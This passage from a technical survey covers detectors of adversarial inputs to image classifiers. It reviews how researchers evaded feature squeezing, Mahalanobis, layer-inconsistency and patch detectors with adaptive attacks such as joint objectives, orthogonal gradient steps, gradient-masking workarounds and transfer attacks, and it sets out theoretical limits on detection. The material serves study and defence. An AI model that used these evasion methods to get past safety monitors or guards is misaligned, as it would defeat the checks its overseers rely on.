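$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\Big), \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

If $S_{95}$ is 0.6 and the median is 0.8, a deviation of 0.05 gives a final score of 1.0 and a deviation of 0.01 gives 1.8. If the median is 0.5 instead, the final score is 0.5 whatever the deviation.

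Under the formula, the stability bonus never moves an input across $S_{95}$, so a guard with its threshold there makes the same decisions as one that uses the median alone. Stoica and colleagues report that, with one base score on CIFAR-10, the bonus reduced the share of anomalies accepted from 54% to 46% at 95% acceptance of normal images. The threshold in that test must therefore have differed from $S_{95}$. On CIFAR-100 the bonus made almost no difference.

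ROSS improved on its base scores under attack. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a budget of 8/255 for perturbing anomalies, it raised the softmax score's AUROC from 0.04 to 0.53. The best version, which uses distance to the classifier's decision boundaries as its base score, reached 0.59 in both directions. It still accepted 82% of the perturbed anomalies at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, every version scored below 0.5 at this budget.

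These attacks took 40 gradient steps on the original score and ignored the noise and the median. Stoica and colleagues argue that ROSS resists gradient attacks because it computes no gradients, but an attacker can still compute gradients through the noisy copies. They tried one attack that accounts for the randomness by averaging gradients over five noisy copies, with a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the simple attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They attribute this to the imprecision of averaged gradients and to noise too small for averaging to help. However, a well-optimised attack on ROSS should do at least as much damage as one that ignores the noise and the median, so the result may only show that this attack was poorly optimised.

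Raising the noise level from 0.025 to the recommended 0.1 reduced the AUROC without an attack from 0.91 to 0.85, but increased it from 0.19 to 0.54 under an attack on anomalies at 8/255. At a noise level of 0.25, the AUROC was 0.59 without an attack and 0.50 with one. Running 25 copies through the network took about 1.2 times as long as running one, because a desktop graphics processor handled them in parallel. A car's computer with less spare capacity could take considerably longer.

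## Detectors for crafted perturbations

Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar images, so they can miss a familiar image that an attacker has slightly altered. Other detectors look for the perturbation itself. Attackers use optimisation to find a perturbation that pushes the image across a decision boundary, and researchers hoped that this process would leave a statistical trace. A guard that detected the trace could reject an altered stop sign without having to identify it as a stop sign.

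### Where the trace might be

Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi introduced in 2017, simplifies the image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Typical simplifications are blurring and rounding pixel values to fewer levels. Suppose an attacker has changed every pixel of a stop sign by 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the guard rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, about 36 apart. If the pixel values cover the scale evenly, rounding erases the change in about 78% of pixels and enlarges it to 36 in the rest. This scrambles the attacker's pattern but should leave the sign readable. The anomaly score is the largest difference that any simplification $s$ makes to the classifier's probabilities $p$, added up over all classes:

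$$g_{\text{squeeze}}(x) = \max_s \big\|p(x) - p(s(x))\big\|_1$$

If the altered sign gets a probability of 0.95 for "speed limit 80" and 0.05 for "stop", and rounding changes these to 0.10 and 0.90, the score is 1.7. On a clean sign the two sets of probabilities should nearly agree, so the score should be close to 0.

Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector that computes the Mahalanobis score in several layers of the network. A small classifier, trained on normal and attacked images, then combines the scores. A stop sign that the network reads as an 80 speed limit sign should have unusual features in at least one of those layers.

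Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look for disagreement between layers. They compared clean images with altered copies and measured how much the difference grew from each layer to the next. Attacks produced abnormal growth at some layer in 87.5% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random crops, flips and noise. In the attacked images, a single step between layers accounted for 70% of the total growth on average.

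At runtime the guard has no clean copy for comparison, so it checks whether the layers fit together. Small networks $R_k$, trained only on normal images, reconstruct the features $z_k$ of earlier layers from the features $z_L$ of the last one. The reconstruction error at layer $k$ is

$$e_k(x) = \big\|z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x))\big\|_2^2$$

and the score depends on both the average error and how strongly the errors concentrate in a few layers. Another test transforms the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes more than the shift in features would suggest. The guard puts both results on a common scale and adds their squares, so an unusually small value looks as suspicious as a large one. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.96 against an attack that needs no gradients and above 0.99 against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. None of these attacks took the detector into account.

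### One objective for the model and the guard

A trace left by an attack is useful for detection only if the attacker can't remove it. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that attacked images of handwritten digits differ from normal ones in the directions along which normal images vary least. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that this difference came from the border pixels, which are black in nearly every picture in the dataset and which the attack brightened slightly. They then made adversarial images without this difference, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector missed them. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference even before changing the attack.

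Most traces are harder to describe, but the attacker doesn't need a description. It is enough to add the detector's score to the attack's objective. The condition $g(x+\delta) \le \tau$ becomes a penalty, which gradient descent handles more easily than a strict limit:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\Big[\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\big) + \max\big(g(x+\delta)-\tau,\ 0\big)\Big]$$

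Here $z_i$ are the logits and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The first term in the brackets is zero once the model classifies the input as $t$, and the second is zero once the guard accepts the input. The constant $c$ weights these two terms against the size of the change, and the attacker tries several values. Carlini and Wagner used an objective of this form against a detector that measured how densely training images surround the input in feature space. They first made an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually caught, and then continued the descent until the detector accepted it.

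The two conditions seldom conflict enough to stop an attacker, who can adjust 3,072 values even in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose that increasing the loss $L$ would also raise the score $g$. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, the attacker can subtract the part of the step that raises the score:

$$d = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|_2^2}\,\nabla g$$

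A small step along $d$ increases the loss and leaves the score almost unchanged. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) turned this idea into an attack. Each step makes only $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the usual progress, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Yun and colleagues measured a median $|\rho|$ of 0.76 for their reconstruction test, which they call a strong trade-off. By the formula, though, the attacker still makes about 65% of the usual progress per step.

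Attackers can also perturb an input until its features at some inner layer match those of a real image from another class, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recommend in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. If an altered stop sign has exactly the same features as a real 80 speed-limit sign at one layer, every later layer computes the same values for both, and so does any detector that reads only those layers. In practice the match is approximate, but it was close enough to evade many detectors.

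Gasimov (2026), in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, found a similar effect in a monitor for traffic signs. A generative model that used only the pixels detected the attacks well, but adding the classifier's features made detection much worse. Gasimov attributes this to the attacked features resembling those of the target class. The attacks were aimed only at the classifier, and the thesis lists attackers who know about the monitor as a limitation.

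### Misleading gradients

The joint attack needs a gradient to lower the detector's score. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Gradients computed through the rounding therefore give the attack no information about how to control the prediction on the squeezed image. The attack may fail for that reason alone, which makes the detector look strong even though images that fool it exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

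Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around a defence that rounds the image. The attacker applies the rounding when computing the output, but treats the rounded image as the original when computing the gradient. This makes each step slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many steps. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence repeats a computation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids the problem.

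An unsuitable objective can make an attack fail, just as a broken gradient can. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that switched off random neurons and rejected an image if the predictions varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images from their first joint attack, because the attack combined the variation and the logits in a single function whose parts differed too much in scale for gradient descent. When they instead optimized images so that many copies of the network, each with random neurons switched off, predicted the same wrong class, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

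Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masking. A single-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without access to the model may do better than one with full access. Random search may find adversarial images that gradient descent misses. Allowing a larger perturbation may not help the attacker. Even an attack with no limit on the perturbation may sometimes fail, although it could replace the stop sign with a picture of an 80 sign.

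### The record from 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had reported when tested against a stronger attack, even though the attack was not designed to evade them. For example, a network that used the outputs of the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and rejected 28% of normal images.

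All ten detectors failed against an attacker with full knowledge of them. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Evading the network that used the inner layers' activations raised the average $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation from 0.169 to 0.227, but the perturbation was still invisible. The detector with random neurons did best, requiring perturbations about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but these were also invisible. The density detector had no useful signal to begin with on CIFAR-10, because the adversarial image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

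Combining detectors did not help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks that defeat feature squeezing with little distortion, whether the guard simplifies the input in one way or several. It also reports that a group of other detectors was hardly more resistant to the paper's attacks than its individual members were.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The only detection method among the seven left the classifier with 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

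By 2020 nearly every new defence came with a test against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless defeated all thirteen defences they examined, several of which were detectors. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. A common mistake was to test a defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and the designers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

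Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and don't claim that the ideas are worthless. But all thirteen had passed peer review at leading conferences, and no single attack would have defeated them all.

### Three recent detectors

Newer papers usually report what happens when the attacker targets the detector. The following results all use a budget of 8/255 per pixel, but they measure different things:

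| Detector | False-alarm rate | Result when the attack targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Layer inconsistency (2025) | About 5% | The attacker fails on 21% to 23% of images |
| GraphRectify (October 2026) | Not reported | AUROC of 0.88 |
| Signature-guided verifier (November 2026) | 5.1% to 5.6% | The guard accepts 51% to 57% of successful attacks |

Yun and colleagues count an attack as failed if the classifier stays correct or the detector rejects the image, and they include only images that the classifier got right before the attack. Even on this generous measure, their detector protected fewer than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, which is worse than adversarial training alone did in tests by Athalye and colleagues. Rejecting half of all normal images raised the protected share to only 69% to 75%.

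Combined with an adversarially trained classifier, the detector protected 93% of images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the attack may have been too weak to test it properly. Yun and colleagues tried three weights for the detector's score in the joint objective. The largest weight made the attack most effective at every false-alarm rate, with and without adversarial training, so a larger one might make it stronger still. They call for stronger attacks and repeated attempts from different starting points.

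A detector that reads a classifier's features stops working when engineers replace the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) found that reusing one unchanged gave an AUROC of only 0.30. Their method, *GraphRectify*, condenses the features at four stages into short vectors and feeds them, with their similarities, to a small network that separates normal from attacked images. When the classifier changes, engineers keep the small network and train only an adapter, with the old classifier running alongside for reference. This gave an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch.

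Those attacks targeted both the classifier and the detector, but their results are suspicious. A single-step attack lowered the AUROC to 0.836, a 20-step attack to 0.874 and a 100-step attack only to 0.912. More steps should help the attacker, and Athalye and colleagues describe the reverse as a symptom of masking. Another possible cause is that the objective gave fixed, equal weights to both aims, so the extra steps may have gone into making the classifier more confidently wrong. Either way, the longer attacks missed weaknesses that one step could find, so 0.877 is probably too high. The design also resembles the network on inner layers that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017, since both detectors are trained on attacks aimed only at the classifier.

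The same two researchers take a different approach in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), where the guard trains against attacks on itself. A second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier. The training attacks have to fool the classifier, lower the verifier's confidence in the true label and imitate the internal features, or "signature", of the target class. The verifier learns to give the true label anyway. At runtime, the guard rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer $\hat y$:

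$$g(x) = 1 - p_{\text{verifier}}(\hat y \mid x)$$

The guard stopped a little under half of the successful attacks, a real improvement on the older scores in the same test. A simplified version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector accepted 97% to 100% of attacks aimed at it, and softmax and energy scores did no better. Without the training on detector-aware attacks, the verifier let through 99.8%. The signatures made detection slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, the guard accepted 57% of attacks with them and 51% without, although they improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

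Each attack in this test had to produce a particular wrong class. An attacker who accepts any wrong class could choose the easiest one and might get through more often. The protection also depends on how the attacker measures the change. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, the guard accepted about 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers. This budget allows a larger change than altering every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255, which gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74.

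The verifier is in effect a second classifier, trained adversarially, and it has the lower accuracy usual for such training. It classified 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks. According to theoretical work on how detection and robust classification are related, it is not a coincidence that a working detector contains a robust classifier.

The figures for all three detectors come from the people who built them. Attacks by other researchers have usually lowered such figures.

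### Visible patches

A patch is easier to look for than a faint perturbation because it is confined to one area and often has a garish texture. Some guards smooth any area where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Others use a network trained to outline patches, or a generative model to find areas that don't look like normal images, and then paint over those areas.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on the same 94,000 images. They used 13 attacks to make 94 kinds of patch for these images, most of them meant to hide a person from a network that locates people. They measured average precision, which rises when the network finds more of the people and reports fewer false ones. It averaged 31% without a defence and about 76% with each of the three best defences (NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard). PAD takes about 30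 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car.

NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet prevented more attacks even though it outlined the patches only moderately well. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, but covering too much may hide the person. In photographs of printed patches, PAD sometimes covered too much because it misidentified people as patches.

Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, were harder to find. NAPGuard raised average precision by 8 points against one attack of this kind, compared with 43 points against a patch with an obviously artificial pattern. This gap exaggerates the difference in detection, because the natural-looking patch did much less harm, leaving average precision at 73% without a defence. But NAPGuard's outlines also matched the natural-looking patches far less well, with an overlap of 11% compared with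 77% for the artificial ones.

Researchers had thought natural-looking patches were hard to detect because they lack fine, high-contrast detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail and concluded that the defences hadn't trained on enough kinds of patch. Retraining three of the defences on the new collection raised average precision by 15 points. On one kind of patch left out of the retraining, SAC improved from 4% to 71%, but Adyolo improved only from 18% to 22%.

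Attackers who knew the defence could substantially bypass most of those without a proof. PAD resisted these attacks well, and DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, resisted them to a lesser extent. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and to DIFFender's randomness. Athalye and colleagues found cases where robustness under these same conditions disappeared when the attack was improved, so a better attack might also defeat PAD and DIFFender.

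Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, resisted for a more promising reason. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations and Jedi for areas with very high entropy, and an attacker who suppresses either also weakens the patch. Researchers had long hoped to find traces like these, which an attack needs in order to work. But both defences were among the weakest in the general comparison, with average precision below 60%. Two of the 11 defences offer proofs of robustness, but only against patches of limited size and number.

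### Attackers who cannot see the guard

A detector that fails against adaptive attacks can still stop attackers who don't know it is there. In one test by Yun and colleagues, an attacker could query the classifier 1,000 times per image but got no response from the detector. The classifier alone stayed correct on only 5.5% of images, while the system with the detector resisted the attack on 97.6%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They intended the test as a check for gradient masking, but it can't show whether the detector's own gradients are masked, because the attack never uses the detector's output. It is better evidence of how the detector would perform against someone who runs an off-the-shelf attack tool on the classifier.

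Keeping the detector's parameters secret gives it limited protection. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker only the type of detector and a separate set of training data. The attacker trained a copy, made images that fooled it, and used them on the real detector. Against the detector network that read inner layers, this worked 84% of the time, and 98% with somewhat larger perturbations. The type of detector must therefore be secret too, which is hard to ensure once a manufacturer has sold the same detector in a million cars.

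The attacker must also be unable to practise against the defence. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) crafted adversarial examples against public models and used them to fool commercial models that interpret images and text. They point out that even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker could test variants through a private account and publish one that works. If each variant had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Someone who wants to fool a car's sign reader could likewise buy the car and test stickers on private land. An online service has the advantage that it can limit queries and watch for repeated, similar ones.

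Even against attackers who don't know about the detector, false alarms limit where these detectors are useful. A false-alarm rate of 5% would make a car brake far too often, but a website that checks uploaded photographs could send the flagged ones to a slower model or a human reviewer. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and at that rate the signature-guided verifier caught only 22% to 29% of the $\ell_\infty$ attacks aimed at it.

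## What theory proves about detecting adversarial inputs

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector of adversarial inputs can build a robust classifier from it. The classifier is robust only to changes half as large as those the detector handles, and running it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Detection at one distance, classification at half

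Tramèr treats the model and its guard as one function $f$, which returns either a label or a rejection, written $\bot$. The function is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on a normal image $x$ with label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and returns either $y$ or $\bot$ for every altered image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The robust risk with detection is the share of normal images for which this fails:

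$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]\Big]$$

Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a guard can't score well by rejecting everything. For a classifier $g$ that can't reject inputs, the robust risk $R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{clf}}(g)$ is one minus the robust accuracy. The distance $d$ can be any metric, including the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ distances.

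The theorem states that a detector with $R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \beta$ yields a classifier with $R^{\varepsilon/2}_{\text{clf}}(g) \le \beta$. The classifier runs the detector on its input $\hat x$ and returns the detector's label if the detector accepts $\hat x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an $x'$ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of $x'$. If there is no such input, it guesses a label.

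To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on $x$, and an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label must be $y$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

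$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

At that distance the detector returns only $y$ or $\bot$. It did not reject $x'$, so the label of $x'$ is $y$.

In a one-dimensional example, class A has one clean point at 0 and class B has one at 10. The detector answers A on $[-1, 1]$ and B on $[9, 11]$, and rejects everything else. An attacker who can move a point by up to 8 can move the A point anywhere from −8 to 8, which doesn't reach the B interval. By symmetry, the B point can't reach the A interval. The detector is therefore robust at distance 8, and the classifier should be robust at 4. If the attacker moves the A point to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where the only accepted inputs lie between 0 and 1, and correctly returns A. For an input at 5, the search would find both A at 1 and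 B at 9, but the guarantee doesn't cover that input because it is more than 4 away from both clean points.

Error-correcting codes rely on the same argument. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, a decoder can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector labels the input, searches within $\varepsilon/2$ for an input with a different label, and rejects if it finds one. Suppose it accepted some $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and gave it a wrong label. Then the point halfway between them would have that wrong label too. This is impossible, because that point is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is robust. On the line, a classifier that separates A from B at 5 is robust at distance 4. The detector built from it rejects inputs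 between 1 and 9, much like the original detector, but accepts everything outside that range.

Neither construction is practical for images, because nobody can reliably search the neighbourhood of an image when the model is a deep network. But the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones, and nobody knows how to close that gap with more computation at runtime. A detector that implies a record-breaking classifier therefore deserves nearly as much scepticism when that classifier is slow as when it is fast.

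### A plausibility test

This gives readers a way to judge a detector without attacking it. They convert its results into a robust accuracy and compare that with the best known classifier at half the perturbation budget. When a paper reports only separate error rates, Tramèr adds them up:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error rate on clean images}$$

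One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a clean error rate of 5% against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 4.0. At half that budget, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. The same detector reportedly did well on handwritten digits with a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace one digit with another, and no detector could identify the change.

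Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best known at the time. These include feature squeezing and the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues. Most had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and other researchers had already broken several.

Robust classifiers have improved since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, with ordinary classifiers. The averages were:

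| Images and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

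The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the best accuracy under attack was 87.28%.

We can use these records to re-examine the eight detectors that Tramèr checked on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard uses fixed perturbation budgets, but a classifier that resists large changes also resists smaller ones. A claim of 81% at 10/255 therefore implies at least 81% at 8/255.

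| Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 | Compared with the 2026 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 1.7 | 90% | 66% | Still higher |
| $\ell_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% | Undecided |
| $\ell_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% | Undecided |
| $\ell_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% | Undecided |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 96% | 85% | Still higher |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% | Lower |
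| $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% | Still higher |
| $\ell_\infty$, 26/255 | 80% | 44% | Still higher |

Four of the eight claims still exceed what any classifier has achieved, even though the leaderboard includes models trained on extra data and Tramèr's CIFAR-10 comparison did not. The 96% claim exceeds even the best clean accuracy of any $\ell_\infty$ model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which is about 95.2%. Three claims remain undecided because they concern $\ell_2$ changes of 1.35 to 2.0, far above the leaderboard's 0.5.

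The signature-guided verifier passes the test easily. Its three error rates on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 add up to about 69%, so its implied accuracy at 4/255 is about 31%. The best classifier has 75% accuracy at 8/255, which is twice that distance. The verifier's figures therefore don't require a breakthrough, though passing the test doesn't prove them right.

The converse implies that, with unlimited computing power, the best classifier could be turned into a detector robust at 16/255 on up to 75% of images. That detector would reject every clean image close to an input that the classifier labels differently, including at least 18% that the classifier labels correctly.

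### What the theorem leaves open

Detection covers twice the distance that robust classification does, sometimes with little computation. Tramèr compared a classifier whose proved robust accuracy was 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 to a separately developed, efficient detector whose proved robust accuracy was 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%, respectively. The theorem therefore allows for a fast detector where the matching classifier would be impractically slow. For the same reason, proofs that robust classification is computationally hard for some task do not carry over to detection.

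The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual way of measuring patch changes does not. Suppose an attacker may cover one small square anywhere on a sign. Covering a square in the top left corner turns $x$ into $\hat x$, and covering another in the bottom right corner turns $\hat x$ into $x'$. Then $x$ and $x'$ differ in two distant places that no single patch of twice the area can cover. We therefore can't conclude from this argument that a good patch detector implies a good patch-resistant classifier.

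Finally, the theorem concerns only the worst case. A detector with a robust risk near 100% may still be quite useful if it stops crude attacks, or attackers who can't test their attacks against it.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Unlike Tramèr's theorem, the guarantee proved in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) covers unrestricted inputs, such as a poster by an empty roadside. The learner may abstain, and it receives the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before selecting which ones to classify.

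The learner needs both the option to reject inputs and access to the test batch before it decides which to reject. If it had to answer everything, it could only guess on inputs unlike any in its training data. If it fixed its rejection rule before seeing the batch, an attacker who found one input that it accepts and misclassifies could submit that input a thousand times. If it sees the batch first, it can detect that the copies form a cluster where there may be no training data.

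Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it. The training examples at 4 and 6 are labeled "yes", and those at 1 and 9 are labeled "no". The interval must start between 1 and 4 and end between 6 and 9, so a learner that rejects inputs in those two stretches makes no errors elsewhere. If every training example is a "no", the interval could be in any gap between them. The learner then rejects the inputs in every gap that contains more than $k$ test inputs and answers "no" everywhere else. It makes at most $k$ errors, since the interval has to fit in one gap.

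The general algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier $h$ in the usual way. It then looks for another classifier $c$ of the same kind that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. It stops after at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds. At that point, the accepted inputs that $h$ gets wrong make up at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test batch, because otherwise the true function would have been a suitable $c$. Normal inputs mostly get through because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

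With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, both the share of errors in the attacked batch and the share of normal inputs that the rule rejects are, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\epsilon^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log_2 2n}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers. The attacker may know everything, including $h$ and the algorithm, and may replace any number of the test inputs. For $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the bound is about 2%. For $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, it is about 650%, which guarantees nothing. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions at least that high. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a better algorithm would not help much for some problems, because no learner can beat the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

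The result also assumes that there are two classes, that some classifier in the set is always right, that the correct answers do not change between training and use, and that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest training errors. A weaker version of the result allows for some noise. Fang and colleagues' learning theory for OOD detection gave such discouraging results partly because its learners see only normal data, whereas the learner here also sees the attacker's inputs.

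A car can't use Rejectron on the road because it has to read each sign before it has seen the rest of the day's signs. A website could run it every night on the day's uploads and remove some images then. But the theorem limits rejections only for normal inputs. If an attacker floods the site with strange images, the algorithm may reject nearly all of them, and somebody has to deal with those rejections.

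### Detecting an input or answering it anyway

Tramèr's theorem does not account for computing time. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a setting that does. A trainer publishes a model $f$, an attacker studies it and sends back a batch of inputs $\mathbf{x}$ of any kind, and a defender responds. All three must run in polynomial time, and the attacker and defender normally draw far fewer examples of the task than the trainer.

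A defender by detection returns only a flag $b$, with $b = 1$ meaning "suspicious". A defender by mitigation also returns its own answers $\mathbf{y}$, which may differ from the model's. Both must rarely flag normal inputs. Against every efficient attacker, they must satisfy, respectively,

$$\Pr\big[\text{err}(\mathbf{x}, f(\mathbf{x})) \le \epsilon \ \text{ or } \ b=1\big] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \Pr\big[\text{err}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ or } \ b=1\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

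For classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector that passes on the model's answers along with its flag already counts as a mitigator. Comparing a mitigator's answers with the model's, and raising a flag if too many differ, gives a detector. This works because each input has only one correct label, so the model must be wrong wherever it disagrees with a correct answer from the mitigator. The signature-guided verifier checks its classifier in much the same way.

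Both conversions take little compute, and neither needs a limit on how far the input may be from normal ones. But the result is weaker than Tramèr's in one respect. The mitigator may also flag inputs, so turning a detector into a mitigator doesn't recover the right label for a rejected stop sign, as Tramèr's slow classifier does.

Comparing outputs does not work when a task has many correct answers. Two good translations of a sentence usually differ, so a guard that flagged every difference would flag nearly everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task and prove that mitigation is possible for it but detection is not.

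Each input in this task has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input of level $k$ is another input, of level at least $k + \lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$. A model trained on $K$ examples can answer inputs up to roughly level $K$. The attacker repeatedly feeds the model its own answers. For $K = 10{,}000$, about 200 repetitions are enough to get from the lowest level to one the model can't handle. The attacker needs hardly any examples because the model's own answers provide the harder inputs.

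Half of the normal inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their difficulty level. The attacker can run the model on encrypted inputs, check the answers with a private key, and submit the first input the model gets wrong. The detector can't distinguish this input from any other encrypted input, however many examples it has drawn. A mitigator can answer it without recognising it as adversarial, because the input is only slightly too hard for the model and on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ fresh examples are enough.

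The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows computing on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. Cryptographers generally accept such assumptions, but the task is artificial, and the theorem does not show that ordinary text or image generation behaves this way. It does rule out a general proof that screening inputs with a detector can make any generative system safe, because for some tasks no good enough detector exists.

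### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

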